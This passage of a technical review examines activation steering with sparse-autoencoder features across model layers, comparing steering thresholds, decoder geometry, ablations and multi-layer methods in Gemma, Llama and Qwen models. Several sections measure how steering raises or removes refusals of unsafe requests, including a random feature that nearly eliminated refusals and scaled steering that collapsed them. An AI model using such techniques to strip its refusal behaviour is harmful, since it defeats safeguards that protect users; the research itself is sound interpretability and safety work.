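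After the last layer, a clamp can affect the output only through the direct path. A perpendicular push of relative strength $r$ multiplies the original logits by $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ and adds the same list of bonuses and penalties at every token. At $r = 1$, the original logits shrink to 71% of their size, as they would if the sampling temperature rose from 1 to about 1.4. Such a clamp can make "Eiffel" more likely, but it can't change how the model interprets the request or give "Eiffel" a larger bonus where it fits better.

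The earlier a push is applied, the more layers process it. These layers can transform it, as when the "primary" feature at layer 8 of a Gemma model led to text about schools. They can also strengthen or weaken it, and small changes compound over many layers. If every later layer amplified the push by 5%, it would be 3.2 times as long after 24 layers but only 1.2 times as long after four. If every layer cancelled 5% of it, 29% would remain after 24 layers and 81% after four. Attention in later layers can also carry the push to other tokens, which can't happen if the push is applied after the last layer.

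*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) describes this compactly by treating all the layers after the edit as one function from the activation to the logits. Its Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that gives the change in each logit for a very small change in the activation. A small push of length $\gamma$ along $d$ changes the logits by about $\gamma J d$, and a standard approximation gives the output shift:

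$$D \approx \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\operatorname{Var}_{w \sim p_0}\big[(J d)_w\big]$$

The variance is over tokens $w$, weighted by their unsteered probabilities $p_0$. Doubling a weak push therefore quadruples the divergence, which gives a good starting guess when matching layers by output shift. Depth matters even after correcting for the length of the residual stream, because $J$ differs at every layer. The formula stops being accurate at the strengths where most clamps work, so the experimenter still has to measure the divergence.

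Whether an early or late layer is better may depend on the clamp's purpose. Late clamps should have predictable effects, mostly on word choice, while early clamps can have broader effects that depend more on how later layers process the particular feature. A clamp meant to insert a word might work best at a late layer, and one meant to change the topic or how the model responds to a request might work better at an earlier one.

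### Steering thresholds in four models

Khan and colleagues measured how strongly they had to push individual features at different depths. They define a feature's steering threshold $\alpha^*$ as the smallest coefficient that raises the refusal rate $B$ by a fixed amount $T$:

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge T\}$$

The researchers set $T$ at 10 percentage points because rewording the prompts in pilot runs changed the rate by only 3 to 4 points. They used 100 requests from SALADBench, a collection of unsafe prompts, and coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. They measured refusals with the keyword classifier and coherence filter described earlier.

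The candidate features were the 300 in each SAE that were active more often on the unsafe requests than on neutral text. Removing those that barely changed the next-token probabilities when amplified left between 75 and 300 per SAE. The table gives the results, and its medians leave out features that never reached the threshold.

| Model and layer | Relative depth | Features tested | Never reached threshold | Median threshold |
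|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 100 | 12% | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 100 | 27% | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | 100 | Outputs collapsed | Not reported |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 75 | 3% | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 100 | 46% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 300 | 0% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 300 | 0% | 5 |

In both Gemma models, more features failed at the deeper layer. In Llama none failed at either layer, and the average threshold rose only from 6.11 to 6.71. A second SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with four times as many features, gave nearly the same result as the first (11% failed). In Qwen3-8B, which the researchers tested only at layer 18 of 36, 15 of 113 features failed.

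The medians hide much of the difference between layers. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, the 46 failures rank above the 54 features that worked, so the median over all 100 features falls near the top of the working group's range and could be well above the reported 5. The coarse grid also hides differences. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 working features had a threshold of 2, 3 or 5, so a moderate change in the strength needed might not show up.

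Khan and colleagues note that the larger Gemma model was much easier to steer at layer 20, where 3% of its features failed, compared with 12% in the smaller model. But layer 20 is in the middle of the larger model and well into the last third of the smaller one. At nearly equal relative depth, the larger model looks harder to steer, since 46% of features failed at its layer 36, compared with 27% at the smaller model's layer 22.

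### Crowded decoder directions

Khan and colleagues mainly wanted to predict these thresholds from the SAE's weights, without steering. For each feature, they calculated the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the most similar other direction in the SAE. They also calculated its neighbour density, the average similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours. They expected features in crowded regions to need less steering, because steering along one direction also moves the activation along similar ones. If the neighbours promote refusal too, their effects add up.

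The table shows rank correlations with the threshold among the features that reached it. A negative correlation means that features with more similar neighbours needed weaker steering.

| Model and layer | Neighbour density | Most similar direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, wider SAE | −0.44 | −0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | −0.51 | −0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.15 (not significant) |
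| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −0.55 | −0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | −0.22 | −0.16 |

The correlation is moderate in Gemma, weak in Llama and absent in Qwen3-8B, where it is about 0.01 for both measures among working features. The Qwen features that failed tended to have more similar neighbours, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

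Even in Gemma, the measures rank features but don't predict the coefficient. A regression explained at most 7% of the variation in thresholds on held-out features. The measures ranked a feature with a threshold of 3 or less above one with a higher threshold 61% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Since most thresholds at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B were 2, 3 or 5, trying those three values would usually be simpler than predicting the right one.

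The paper concludes that the relationship weakens with depth, but the trend isn't steady. In Gemma-2-2B, it became stronger from layer 20 to layer 22, then disappeared at layer 24. In Llama, the correlation with neighbour density was slightly stronger at the later layer, while the other correlation was weaker. In Gemma-2-9B, the drop from −0.55 to −0.33 could be chance, given samples of 73 and 54 features (p ≈ 0.14). The strongest evidence for weakening is therefore the result at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the only layer where the outputs had collapsed.

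The neighbour explanation is plausible but unproven. In Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times more aligned with an average "refusal direction" than those of hard-to-steer features. But if a feature is aligned with refusal, its nearest neighbours will be too, so the feature's own alignment could explain both its low threshold and its neighbours' alignment. Khan and colleagues could test this by checking whether neighbour density still predicts the threshold among features equally aligned with refusal.

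### Do late layers really need stronger steering?

The difference between 3% and 46% is too large to be sampling noise, but it may be due more to the coefficients than to the layers. It isn't clear whether the coefficients in this study are raw lengths. If they are, their relative strength falls as the residual stream grows, and more features would fail at late layers even if the model were equally sensitive at every depth.

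In Llama, correcting for the growth of the residual stream could reverse the trend. The average threshold rose by about 10% between layers 15 and 23, while the stream's length grew by about half, assuming it roughly equals the layer index. As a fraction of that length, the average threshold would fall from about 0.41 to 0.29, so refusal features would be easier to steer at the later layer.

The researchers also give opposite explanations for their results at two deep layers. They attribute the collapse at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B to coefficients that acted more strongly there, and the failures at layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B to coefficients that were too small. Each explanation could be true of its own model, but together they don't show that steering needs greater strength at deeper layers. The researchers recommend setting the coefficients separately for each layer in future work.

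The comparison is also uncertain because the keyword classifier found only 57.5% of refusals. If that share was the same throughout, the true refusal rate would have to rise by about 17 points for the measured rate to rise by 10. The share may also differ between layers. If refusals produced by steering at late layers used stock phrases less often, the classifier would miss more of them, and more late-layer features would appear to fail.

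Khan and colleagues report that refusals fell substantially at a coefficient of −20, as evidence that the failed features at layer 36 do affect the model. This evidence is weak, because almost any steering that disrupts the model could produce the same drop in a keyword count. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering Qwen3-1.7B with a random feature cut the refusal rate from 41.7% to 0.3% on one set of prompts. Khan and colleagues don't describe any steering with random directions. Their random control shuffles the geometry measures among the features, which tests the correlations but not the steering.

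The study also includes no layer in the first 45% of any model, so it can't show whether middle layers are easier to steer than early ones. All three layers tested in Gemma-2-2B are in its last quarter. Many late features in Gemma 2 failed at coefficients that worked for nearly all features in the middle of the larger model. Rerunning layers 20 and 36 of the larger model at equal relative strengths, and scoring the outputs with a judge instead of keywords, would show whether this difference is real.

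### The case for middle layers

Researchers usually steer somewhere near the middle of a model. The common argument is that early layers deal mostly with individual words and final layers with the next token, so abstract concepts should be in between. The argument is reasonable, but many studies chose their layer without testing it:

- Templeton and colleagues used only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features.
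- Jørgensen and Hansen picked layer 32 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B early in their project because they expected the second half of the model to steer reasonably well.
- Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, used layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B because they believed it was the only one with a public SAE. They say a later check supported the choice. (Khan and colleagues used public SAEs for the same model at layers 15 and 23.)

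Successful examples will cluster in the middle if that is where most people look.

Some studies compared layers, though often with other methods. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that layer 14 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B worked best for making the model more or less willing to accept correction. Their steering vector came from contrasting prompts, not from an SAE. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trained a small network to adjust many SAE features at once, and got its best results at layer 12 of a Gemma 2 model. A linear classifier also distinguished preferred from rejected replies best at that layer. Classifier accuracy would be a quick way to choose a layer if it worked for single features, but a feature that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer the model towards it.

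McKenzie and colleagues ran a test closer to single-feature steering, though they were studying how models recover from it. Their SAE for Llama-3.3-70B came from layer 50 of 80, but they got better results by adding its decoder directions at layer 33. In Gemma-2-27B they tried layers 22 and 34 of 46 and kept layer 22 because it produced more recoveries. They suggest that earlier edits leave more layers to process and correct the disturbance. Both results seem to favour middle layers, but a layer where the model often undoes the steering may be a poor choice for someone who wants the steering to last.

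### A sweep over six layers

*DLM-Scope* compares single SAE features over a wider range of depths. It mainly studies diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over repeated passes, but Wang and colleagues also steered Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary model with 28 layers. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features at six layers and steered 30-token continuations of neutral openings such as "She saw a". Their score is the gain in the concept rating minus 0.3 times the relative rise in perplexity.

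| Layer of Qwen-2.5-7B | Relative depth | Concept gain | Rise in perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.16 | 39% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.18 | 34% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 36% | 0.18 | 35% | 0.08 |
| 14 | 50% | 0.22 | 26% | 0.14 |
| 23 | 82% | 0.28 | 43% | 0.15 |
| 27 | 96% | 0.03 | 19% | −0.02 |

The best results come from layers 14 and 23, which are much farther apart than "the middle" suggests. Layer 23 scores higher at the paper's perplexity weight of 0.3, but layer 14 would score higher at any weight above about 0.35. Perplexity is also a doubtful penalty, since successful steering can raise it.

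The low score at layer 27 may mean only that the steering was too weak there, since that layer also had the smallest rise in perplexity. The paper's settings list one strength for Qwen, a factor of 2 multiplied by a scale that varies between samples. If the table uses that strength at every layer, it doesn't compare the layers at equal relative strength or at each layer's best strength.

Very early layers can also fail in the opposite way. At layer 1 of LLaMA-3-8B, the score was −2.29 with a concept gain of 0.08, which implies perplexity rose to almost nine times its original value. The residual stream has its smallest norm at the start of a Llama model, so a push that is moderate elsewhere could easily be too strong there.

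In the diffusion model Dream-7B, the best layer was 27, with scores of 0.38 and 0.29 for two kinds of SAE, but the same layer was the worst in Qwen. Dream applies the push on each of 30 passes and processes the partly written text again after each one. This gives a late push more chances to influence the result, which may explain the difference. A relative depth that works well in one kind of model may therefore work badly in another.

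These results make a middle layer a sensible starting point and about 40% to 80% of a model's depth a sensible range to search. They don't justify testing only one middle layer. The refusal clamp in Phi-3 Mini had a strong effect at 19% depth, and in AxBench, whether layer 20 or layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B worked better depended on how the researchers selected features.

Public SAEs now make a better grid possible. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, which have 24 to 64 layers each. Its two steering case studies, one that stops a model from slipping into Chinese and one that makes it write in classical Chinese, do not compare layers. Gemma Scope 2, the collection for Gemma 3 used in the medical study above, would also allow such a comparison, but there seems to be no published steering sweep that uses it.

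Testing ten features at each of eight layers in Qwen3-8B, with six strengths and 50 prompts, would require 24,000 short replies, before adding controls. Most of the Qwen-Scope SAEs were trained on base models, so an experimenter who wants to steer a chat model should first check that the features still respond to the same text in that model. The Qwen team excluded unusually long activation vectors, often those of the first token, from training, so the experimenter should leave out the same tokens when measuring the typical residual length at each layer.

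## Whether layers use features in the same way

Steering scores alone can't show whether two layers use a feature in the same way. The layers can need different steering strengths even if the model uses the concept the same way at both, because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth and the SAEs differ in quality. Steering can also produce similar text from two layers that use the concept differently.

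### Four claims that need separate tests

"The model uses this feature in the same way at every layer" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same direction persists across layers | Measure the cosine similarity between decoder directions | Whether any layer reads the direction |
| The same concept has a feature at every layer | Check whether the features activate on the same labelled text | Whether they affect the output |
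| Clamping the concept's feature has the same effect at every layer | Compare the changes in output on the same prompts | Whether the model uses the feature when nobody clamps it |
| The model relies on the feature at every layer | Zero-ablate it on prompts where it is active | Which later layers needed it |

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the 19 features for the tower in Llama 3.1 8B cover every layer in the SAE collection, with six at layer 3, three at layer 7, eight at layers 11 to 23 and two at layer 27. Finding features at every layer doesn't show that the 19 directions are similar, that clamping each one has the same effect, or that the model relies on any of them.

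The best evidence that layers use features in the same way would be if steering at equal relative strength changed the same outputs on the same prompts at widely separated layers, and ablations hurt the same tasks at each. The best evidence that they use features differently would be a difference in the kind of change. For example, clamping a school feature at an early layer might make a model write about pupils and teachers, while clamping one at a late layer only makes it repeat "school". A difference in the size of the change is weaker evidence, because it can come from the norm of the residual stream or from the SAE.

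A feature can have different effects on different prompts even at a single layer, so comparisons between layers need that variation as a baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how all the output logits changed. Few features pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Features tied to stored facts, such as the country a city is in, usually had effects spread over several directions. Features that helped with copying or following a rule in the prompt mostly had effects with no simple structure, as expected if the word to copy changes each time.

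A comparison of layers should therefore hold the prompt fixed. If $\delta_l(c)$ is the list of logit changes that a clamp at layer $l$ causes on prompt $c$, the similarity between layers $l$ and $m$ is

$$\text{sim}(l, m) = \text{average over } c \text{ of } \cos\big(\delta_l(c),\, \delta_m(c)\big)$$

Steering with an unrelated feature at the same two layers and the same strength gives a baseline for the similarity score. If the baseline is almost as high as the score for the original feature, most of the similarity comes from general disturbance rather than from the concept.

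### A signal carried forward

Neighbouring layers will usually pass such a test whether or not they use the feature. Consider a layer whose output is $f(x)$. Adding $\alpha d$ to the residual stream just before this layer, rather than just after it, changes the stream that leaves the layer only by $f(x + \alpha d) - f(x)$. If adding $\alpha d$ does not change the layer's output, this difference is zero and both edits have the same effect on the model's output. Similar results at layers 15 and 16 may therefore mean only that the residual stream carries the same signal past both layers.

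The same comparison is also useful over longer distances. Adding the same vector, with the same length, at layer 10 in one run and at layer 20 in another shows how layers 11 to 20 respond to it, because any difference between the outputs comes entirely from those layers. If the outputs match, the layers mostly pass the vector on. If adding it at layer 10 turns "primary" into text about schools and adding it at layer 20 doesn't, the layers in between caused the change. Using each layer's own feature would make the comparison harder to interpret, because the vector would change along with the layer.

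Ablation has a similar problem. Removing a feature from the stream at layer 10 removes it for every later layer, unless one of them writes it again. A drop in performance shows that something after layer 10 needed the signal, but not that layer 11 did. To test layer 11 alone, an experimenter can hide the feature from that layer and leave the stream untouched:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + f(x - z_f d_f)$$

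Repeating this edit at each layer would show which layers use the feature. The ablation studies below remove the feature from the residual stream itself, so they measure how much all later layers together rely on it.

Kaneko and colleagues measured how much neighbouring layers resemble each other simply because the residual stream changes slowly. They predicted the next layer's feature values from the current layer, and compared the results with a control that assumed the layer between leaves the stream unchanged. The control explained 32% of the variance, averaged over eight models, while ordinary SAEs with a fitted linear map between layers averaged about 31%. By this measure, ordinary SAE features at neighbouring layers match no more closely than they would if the stream did not change.

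### Matching features from layer to layer

Direct comparisons show that decoder directions change sharply at the start of a model and less between later layers. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared each feature with the closest one in the next layer and counted the two as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.3.

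| Transition | GPT-2 small, features with no match | Gemma-2-2B, features with no match |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later layers | About 30 to 40% | Under 5% |

A cosine of 0.3 is three times the average for random pairs of features, but it still allows an angle of 73 degrees between the two directions. Most features in the middle of Gemma therefore have a related feature in the next layer, but not necessarily an identical one. A second measure compares the 50 main directions of each layer's full set of decoder vectors. It is 1 when two layers share the same subspace and 0 when their subspaces are perpendicular. For GPT-2, it rises from 0.26 at the first transition to above 0.9 afterwards. For Gemma, it starts at 0.23 and averages only 0.51 from layer 5 onwards. The two measures therefore give similar results for GPT-2 but quite different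 ones for Gemma.

The paper is mainly about single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". Researchers can check what these features mean against the vocabulary, without relying on a written label. In GPT-2 small, 331 of the 364 single-token features found from activations were in layer 0. Their directions also persisted better than those of other features. From layer 0 to layer 1, their similarity to their closest match was 10.7 standard deviations above chance, compared with 4.0 for features that respond to many different words.

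Closely matched directions usually kept their meaning. In GPT-2, the written descriptions of the best-matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for poorly matched pairs. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. But many of the best matches were proper names such as "Cruz" and "Matt", whose meanings probably change less with depth than those of abstract concepts.

### Removing single-token features at every layer

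To test how much models rely on features, Cho and colleagues removed single-token features throughout five models. They selected features whose decoder directions pointed much more towards one token's embedding than towards any other's. A token's embedding is the vector that represents it at the start of the stream. They subtracted $z_f d_f$ wherever each feature was active in 4,096 passages of web text and measured the change in the token's final logit. This subtraction leaves the reconstruction error in place.

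Cho and colleagues compared removing a single-token feature with removing control features at comparable strength, measuring the same token's logit each time. The controls came from the same SAE and had average activations within a factor of two of the single-token feature's. Removing the single-token feature lowered its token's logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 conditions, each of which was one layer of one model with one kind of SAE.

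The table gives the average logit change in the first and last quarters of each model's layers. For Gemma-2-9B and Llama, these averages are unweighted means of the published figures for each layer. BatchTopK SAEs keep a fixed average number of active features per token.

| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.020 | −0.262 |
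| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.06 | −0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.070 | −0.229 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.76 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | Not reported | Not reported |

The paper's headline figure, that late ablations do 13 to 30 times more direct damage than early ones, comes from Gemma-2-2B. The ratio is about 6 in Gemma-2-9B and 3 to 4 in Gemma-3-1B. The trend reverses in Llama, where the average drop is largest at layer 1, at 1.83, which cuts a token's odds by 84%, and is 0.11 at layer 30.

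Significant effects can also be very small. The median single-token feature in Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope lowered its token's logit by 0.0024, which reduces the token's odds by about 0.2%. A random control wouldn't be expected to affect that token, so even a tiny effect can exceed the control's. Cho and colleagues therefore tried controls whose directions were as close as possible to the token's embedding. The single-token features still lowered the logit significantly more in eight of nine tests. But at layer 1 of Llama, these stricter controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, so most of the drop there may come from the general direction rather than the particular feature.

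### What the depth trend measures

The rise in direct damage with depth is partly due to what the experiment measures. An early feature for "triangle" is active when that word appears in the input, but the experiment measures the logit for "triangle" as the next word. A model could depend heavily on the information that the current word is "triangle" without predicting the same word again. Late layers have more output features, which promote the word whose logit is measured. The trend therefore doesn't show that the model relies less on early features.

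The ablations also remove vectors of different lengths at different layers. SAE activations tend to be larger where the residual stream vectors are longer, so an ablation at a late layer probably removes a longer vector. The controls correct for this within a layer but not between layers. Dividing each logit drop by the length of the vector removed would make the layers easier to compare.

Early ablations did 4 to 16 times more total damage to later layers than late ablations did. Cho and colleagues measured this damage by using the logit lens to read the token's standing at each later layer. They interpret the results as a division of roles, in which early features provide input to later layers and late features determine the output.

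However, early layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, the first six layers have an average of 22.5 layers after them and the last six have 2.5, a ratio of 9. If the total is a sum over later layers, as the term suggests, equal damage to each would already produce a ratio of about 9. Three of the four measured ratios are between 4 and 7, and only Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, at 16, clearly exceeds 9. The evidence that an early ablation damages each later layer more than a late one does is therefore much weaker than the totals suggest. Reporting the average damage per later layer would settle this.

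### How much of a layer profile belongs to the SAE

An SAE can make a model appear to rely on a layer more or less than it does. Cho and colleagues measured "recovery", the share of features whose token keeps a similar rank in a logit-lens reading after the ablation. A token counts if its new rank is at most double the old one, or at most 5. Recovery was 96 to 98% with LlamaScope and 62 to 71% with GemmaScope on Gemma 2. They conclude that LlamaScope features are redundant, with other features making up for the loss, and that the model depends more on individual GemmaScope features.

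This comparison changes both the model and the SAE, since the LlamaScope results come from Llama models and the GemmaScope results from Gemma models. It is also hard to reconcile with the logits, because the median Llama ablation lowered the final logit by 0.37, far more than in any Gemma run. The model therefore did not simply compensate for the ablation.

Another possible explanation is that Gemma models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and compute output logits, while Llama 3.1 8B uses separate matrices. The experiment selects features that point towards an input embedding, but the logit lens uses the output matrix. In Llama, removing such a feature may therefore barely change the lens reading even if later layers depend on it. This would also help explain why direct damage doesn't rise with depth in Llama. Selecting features by the output matrix instead would test this explanation.

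Comparisons within one model are better evidence that the choice of SAE matters. In Gemma-3-1B, 9 of 26 layers had a significant drop with GemmaScope and 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. Recovery was 91% with GemmaScope and 68% with BatchTopK. A researcher with only the GemmaScope results could conclude that most layers of this model don't need single-token features.

Cho and colleagues also compared 627 pairs of features that stood for the same token at the same layer of the same Gemma model but came from different SAEs. Removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for GemmaScope. In layers 0 to 18 the average drops were 324 and 112 places, while in later layers the two families were similar. The choice of SAE therefore changed how the effect varied across layers as well as its overall size. Recovery was nearly the same for these matched pairs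 (67.5% and 65.6%), which is another reason to doubt that recovery differs consistently between the families.

The SAEs agreed more on some tokens than on others. For tokens from code and mathematics, 93% of pairs disrupted about the same number of later layers under both SAEs, compared with only 29% for function words such as "the" and "of". One feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the logit by 0.38 at layer 22 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

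Changing an SAE's sparsity can alter a feature's effect about as much as changing the layer. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature from a TopK SAE lowered its token's logit by 0.152 when the SAE allowed 25 active features per token, but by 0.036 when it allowed 100. With more active features, each one probably carries less of the signal. SAEs at deeper layers often need more active features to reconstruct equally well, so a researcher comparing layers could mistake this effect for a change in the model. In JumpReLU SAEs, the drop was about 0.04 at all three sparsity levels.

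The results also have a narrow scope. The selection rule keeps at most the top 1% of features in each layer, so the count doesn't measure how common single-token features are at each depth. More importantly, a feature for one word is closely tied to the model's vocabulary at both input and output. A feature for sycophancy or for errors in code has no single token whose logit should fall, and its layer profile could be quite different. Cho and colleagues argue that if SAEs differ even on single words, they will probably differ at least as much on complex concepts. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

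### Eight Eiffel Tower features against one

If layers use a concept in different ways, steering several of them together might work better than steering one. The Eiffel Tower experimenter tried two features, from layers 15 and 19, and then eight, from layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Eight strengths are too many to tune with a simple grid search, so the experimenter used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of the score to past trials and uses it to choose the next settings.

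Both combinations were only marginally better than the single feature at layer 15. Fluency and instruction following improved, but the concept rating fell slightly. The features at layers 15 and 19 respond to several of the same passages, so the gain may be small because they detect the same signal. If so, steering at layer 15 would already activate the feature at layer 19, and steering at both layers would add little beyond what stronger steering at layer 15 could achieve.

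An experimenter can check this by clamping only the layer-15 feature and recording the activation at layer 19. The direct path alone should change that activation by $\alpha$ times the dot product of the layer-19 encoder weights and the layer-15 decoder direction. A larger change would show that the layers in between amplify the concept, and a smaller change would show that they suppress it.

The result is weak evidence for redundancy, because the score was noisy and the optimiser may not have found the best eight strengths. The experimenter also left out the features at layers 3, 7 and 27, which were the most likely to play a different role.

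### One feature in every layer

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) reports larger gains from steering many layers. The method records SAE activations while the model writes its answers and correlates each feature's activation with whether the answer was correct. It then adds the decoder directions of the best-correlated features to the residual stream, starting at the last token of the prompt. Each feature's steering coefficient is its average activation on correct answers, so there is no need to search for a strength.

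The experiment compared three versions: the single best feature across all layers, the best feature from each layer, and a pruned set of only the features that improved results on validation data. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B in percent. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, SimpleQA asks short factual questions, HarmBench measures refusals of harmful requests, and XSTest measures whether a model refuses when it should and answers when it should.

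| Task | No steering | One feature | One per layer | Pruned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.4 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| BBQ, unambiguous | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| HarmBench | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| XSTest | 86.4 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

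Steering one feature in every layer gives a higher average score than steering a single feature on six of the eight tasks (five according to the paper's text), though the difference on SimpleQA is only 0.06 points. The gains are clearest on MMLU and HarmBench. On GSM8K, steering every layer lowered the average by 14 points, with a standard deviation of 24 over three runs. Those figures would fit two runs near the normal score and one that fell to around 12%. GSM8K answers are long, so steering has more tokens on which to disrupt the calculation.

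Part of the HarmBench gain comes from the model refusing more requests in general. Slides for a conference talk on the method (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) show the effect of scaling all the coefficients up or down together in one run on Gemma-2-2B.

| Scale | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
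| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At the standard strength, refusals rose by 14 points on harmful requests and by almost 20 points on harmless ones. The increase on harmless requests contradicts the paper's statement that needless refusals remain low. The XSTest row in the earlier table doesn't show this increase, probably because it uses features selected for XSTest. At twice the standard strength, refusals of both kinds collapsed while MMLU accuracy fell by only 2 points, so MMLU accuracy was a poor indicator of the change in refusals.

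### Do the two results conflict?

The experiments differ in total strength, which may explain why their results seem to disagree about whether steering more layers helps. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the single feature was already at its best strength, about 1.6 to 2 times its maximum activation. *CorrSteer* held its single feature at an ordinary activation level, so adding 24 more features also made the intervention much stronger. The sum of 25 vectors of equal length is five times as long as one of them if they are perpendicular to each other, and 25 times as long if they all point the same way. The improvement over one feature in *CorrSteer* may therefore come from the added strength and not from steering several layers.

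The features also differ in what they represent. All eight Eiffel Tower features represented the same concept, whereas *CorrSteer* picks whatever correlates best with success at each layer. On MMLU, 11 of the 25 layers contributed features for things like semicolons, colons and XML, and the other 14 contributed features for subjects such as medicine and research. Steering with only the features from those 14 layers gave 55.1% accuracy and kept 89% of the gain. Combining different features can help even if every layer would use a given feature in the same way.

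On Llama 3.1 8B, pruning kept features from 24 of 31 layers for MMLU, 27 for HarmBench, 14 and 17 for the two parts of BBQ, and only 5 for MMLU-Pro. If pruning keeps any feature that improves the score on noisy validation data, about half would pass even if none had an effect. The BBQ counts are therefore about what chance would produce, while the MMLU and HarmBench counts suggest that features at many depths can help.

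A fair test, which neither experiment ran, would hold the total intervention constant. An experimenter could choose one feature for the same concept at each of eight layers, then steer with one, two, four or all eight, scaling the strengths so that the shift in the output on unrelated prompts stays the same. If steering at all eight layers still did no better than steering at the best single one, redundancy would be the most likely explanation. If it did better, the additional layers would be contributing something that stronger steering at one layer can't replace.

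### Training features to match across layers

When SAEs are trained separately, researchers have to guess which features correspond across layers, so several methods build the correspondence into the training. A crosscoder reads the residual stream at several layers and produces one shared set of features. Each feature has its own decoder direction at every layer, so "the same feature" has a definite meaning even if its direction changes. The training assumes this correspondence, though. A crosscoder can show that one activation value helps to reconstruct the residual stream at several layers, but not that those layers use the feature in the same way.

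In sparse-to-sparse learning, Kaneko and colleagues train separate features for each layer to predict the features of the next layer. They first train the last layer's features to preserve the model's output, then work backwards. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Large. Predictability is the share of variance in the next layer's feature values that a linear map explains. The sentiment column gives the average change in the probability that a classifier rates the model's text as positive, at an output shift of 0.05 nats.

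| Method | Link between layers | Predictability | Sentiment change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | None | 34% | 0.162 |
| Shared encoder | The same encoder weights at every layer | 29% | 0.133 |
| End-to-end SAE | None, but trained to preserve the output | 35% | 0.174 |
| Crosscoder | One feature list for all layers | 42% | 0.178 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | Features predict those of the next layer | 60% | 0.197 |

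Using the same encoder for every layer gave the worst results in both columns. This is some evidence against the idea that a concept is represented the same way at every layer. But the poor results may be partly a training problem, because a single encoder has to handle vectors whose lengths vary widely between layers.

Methods with better matching generally steered better, but the relationship is loose. The end-to-end SAE, which has no link between layers, steered almost as well as the crosscoder. Training features to affect the output may therefore help about as much as linking them. Sparse-to-sparse learning does both, so its lead could come from either or both. Every method in the table steered all layers at once, so we can't tell from these results whether one linked feature has the same effect at different layers.

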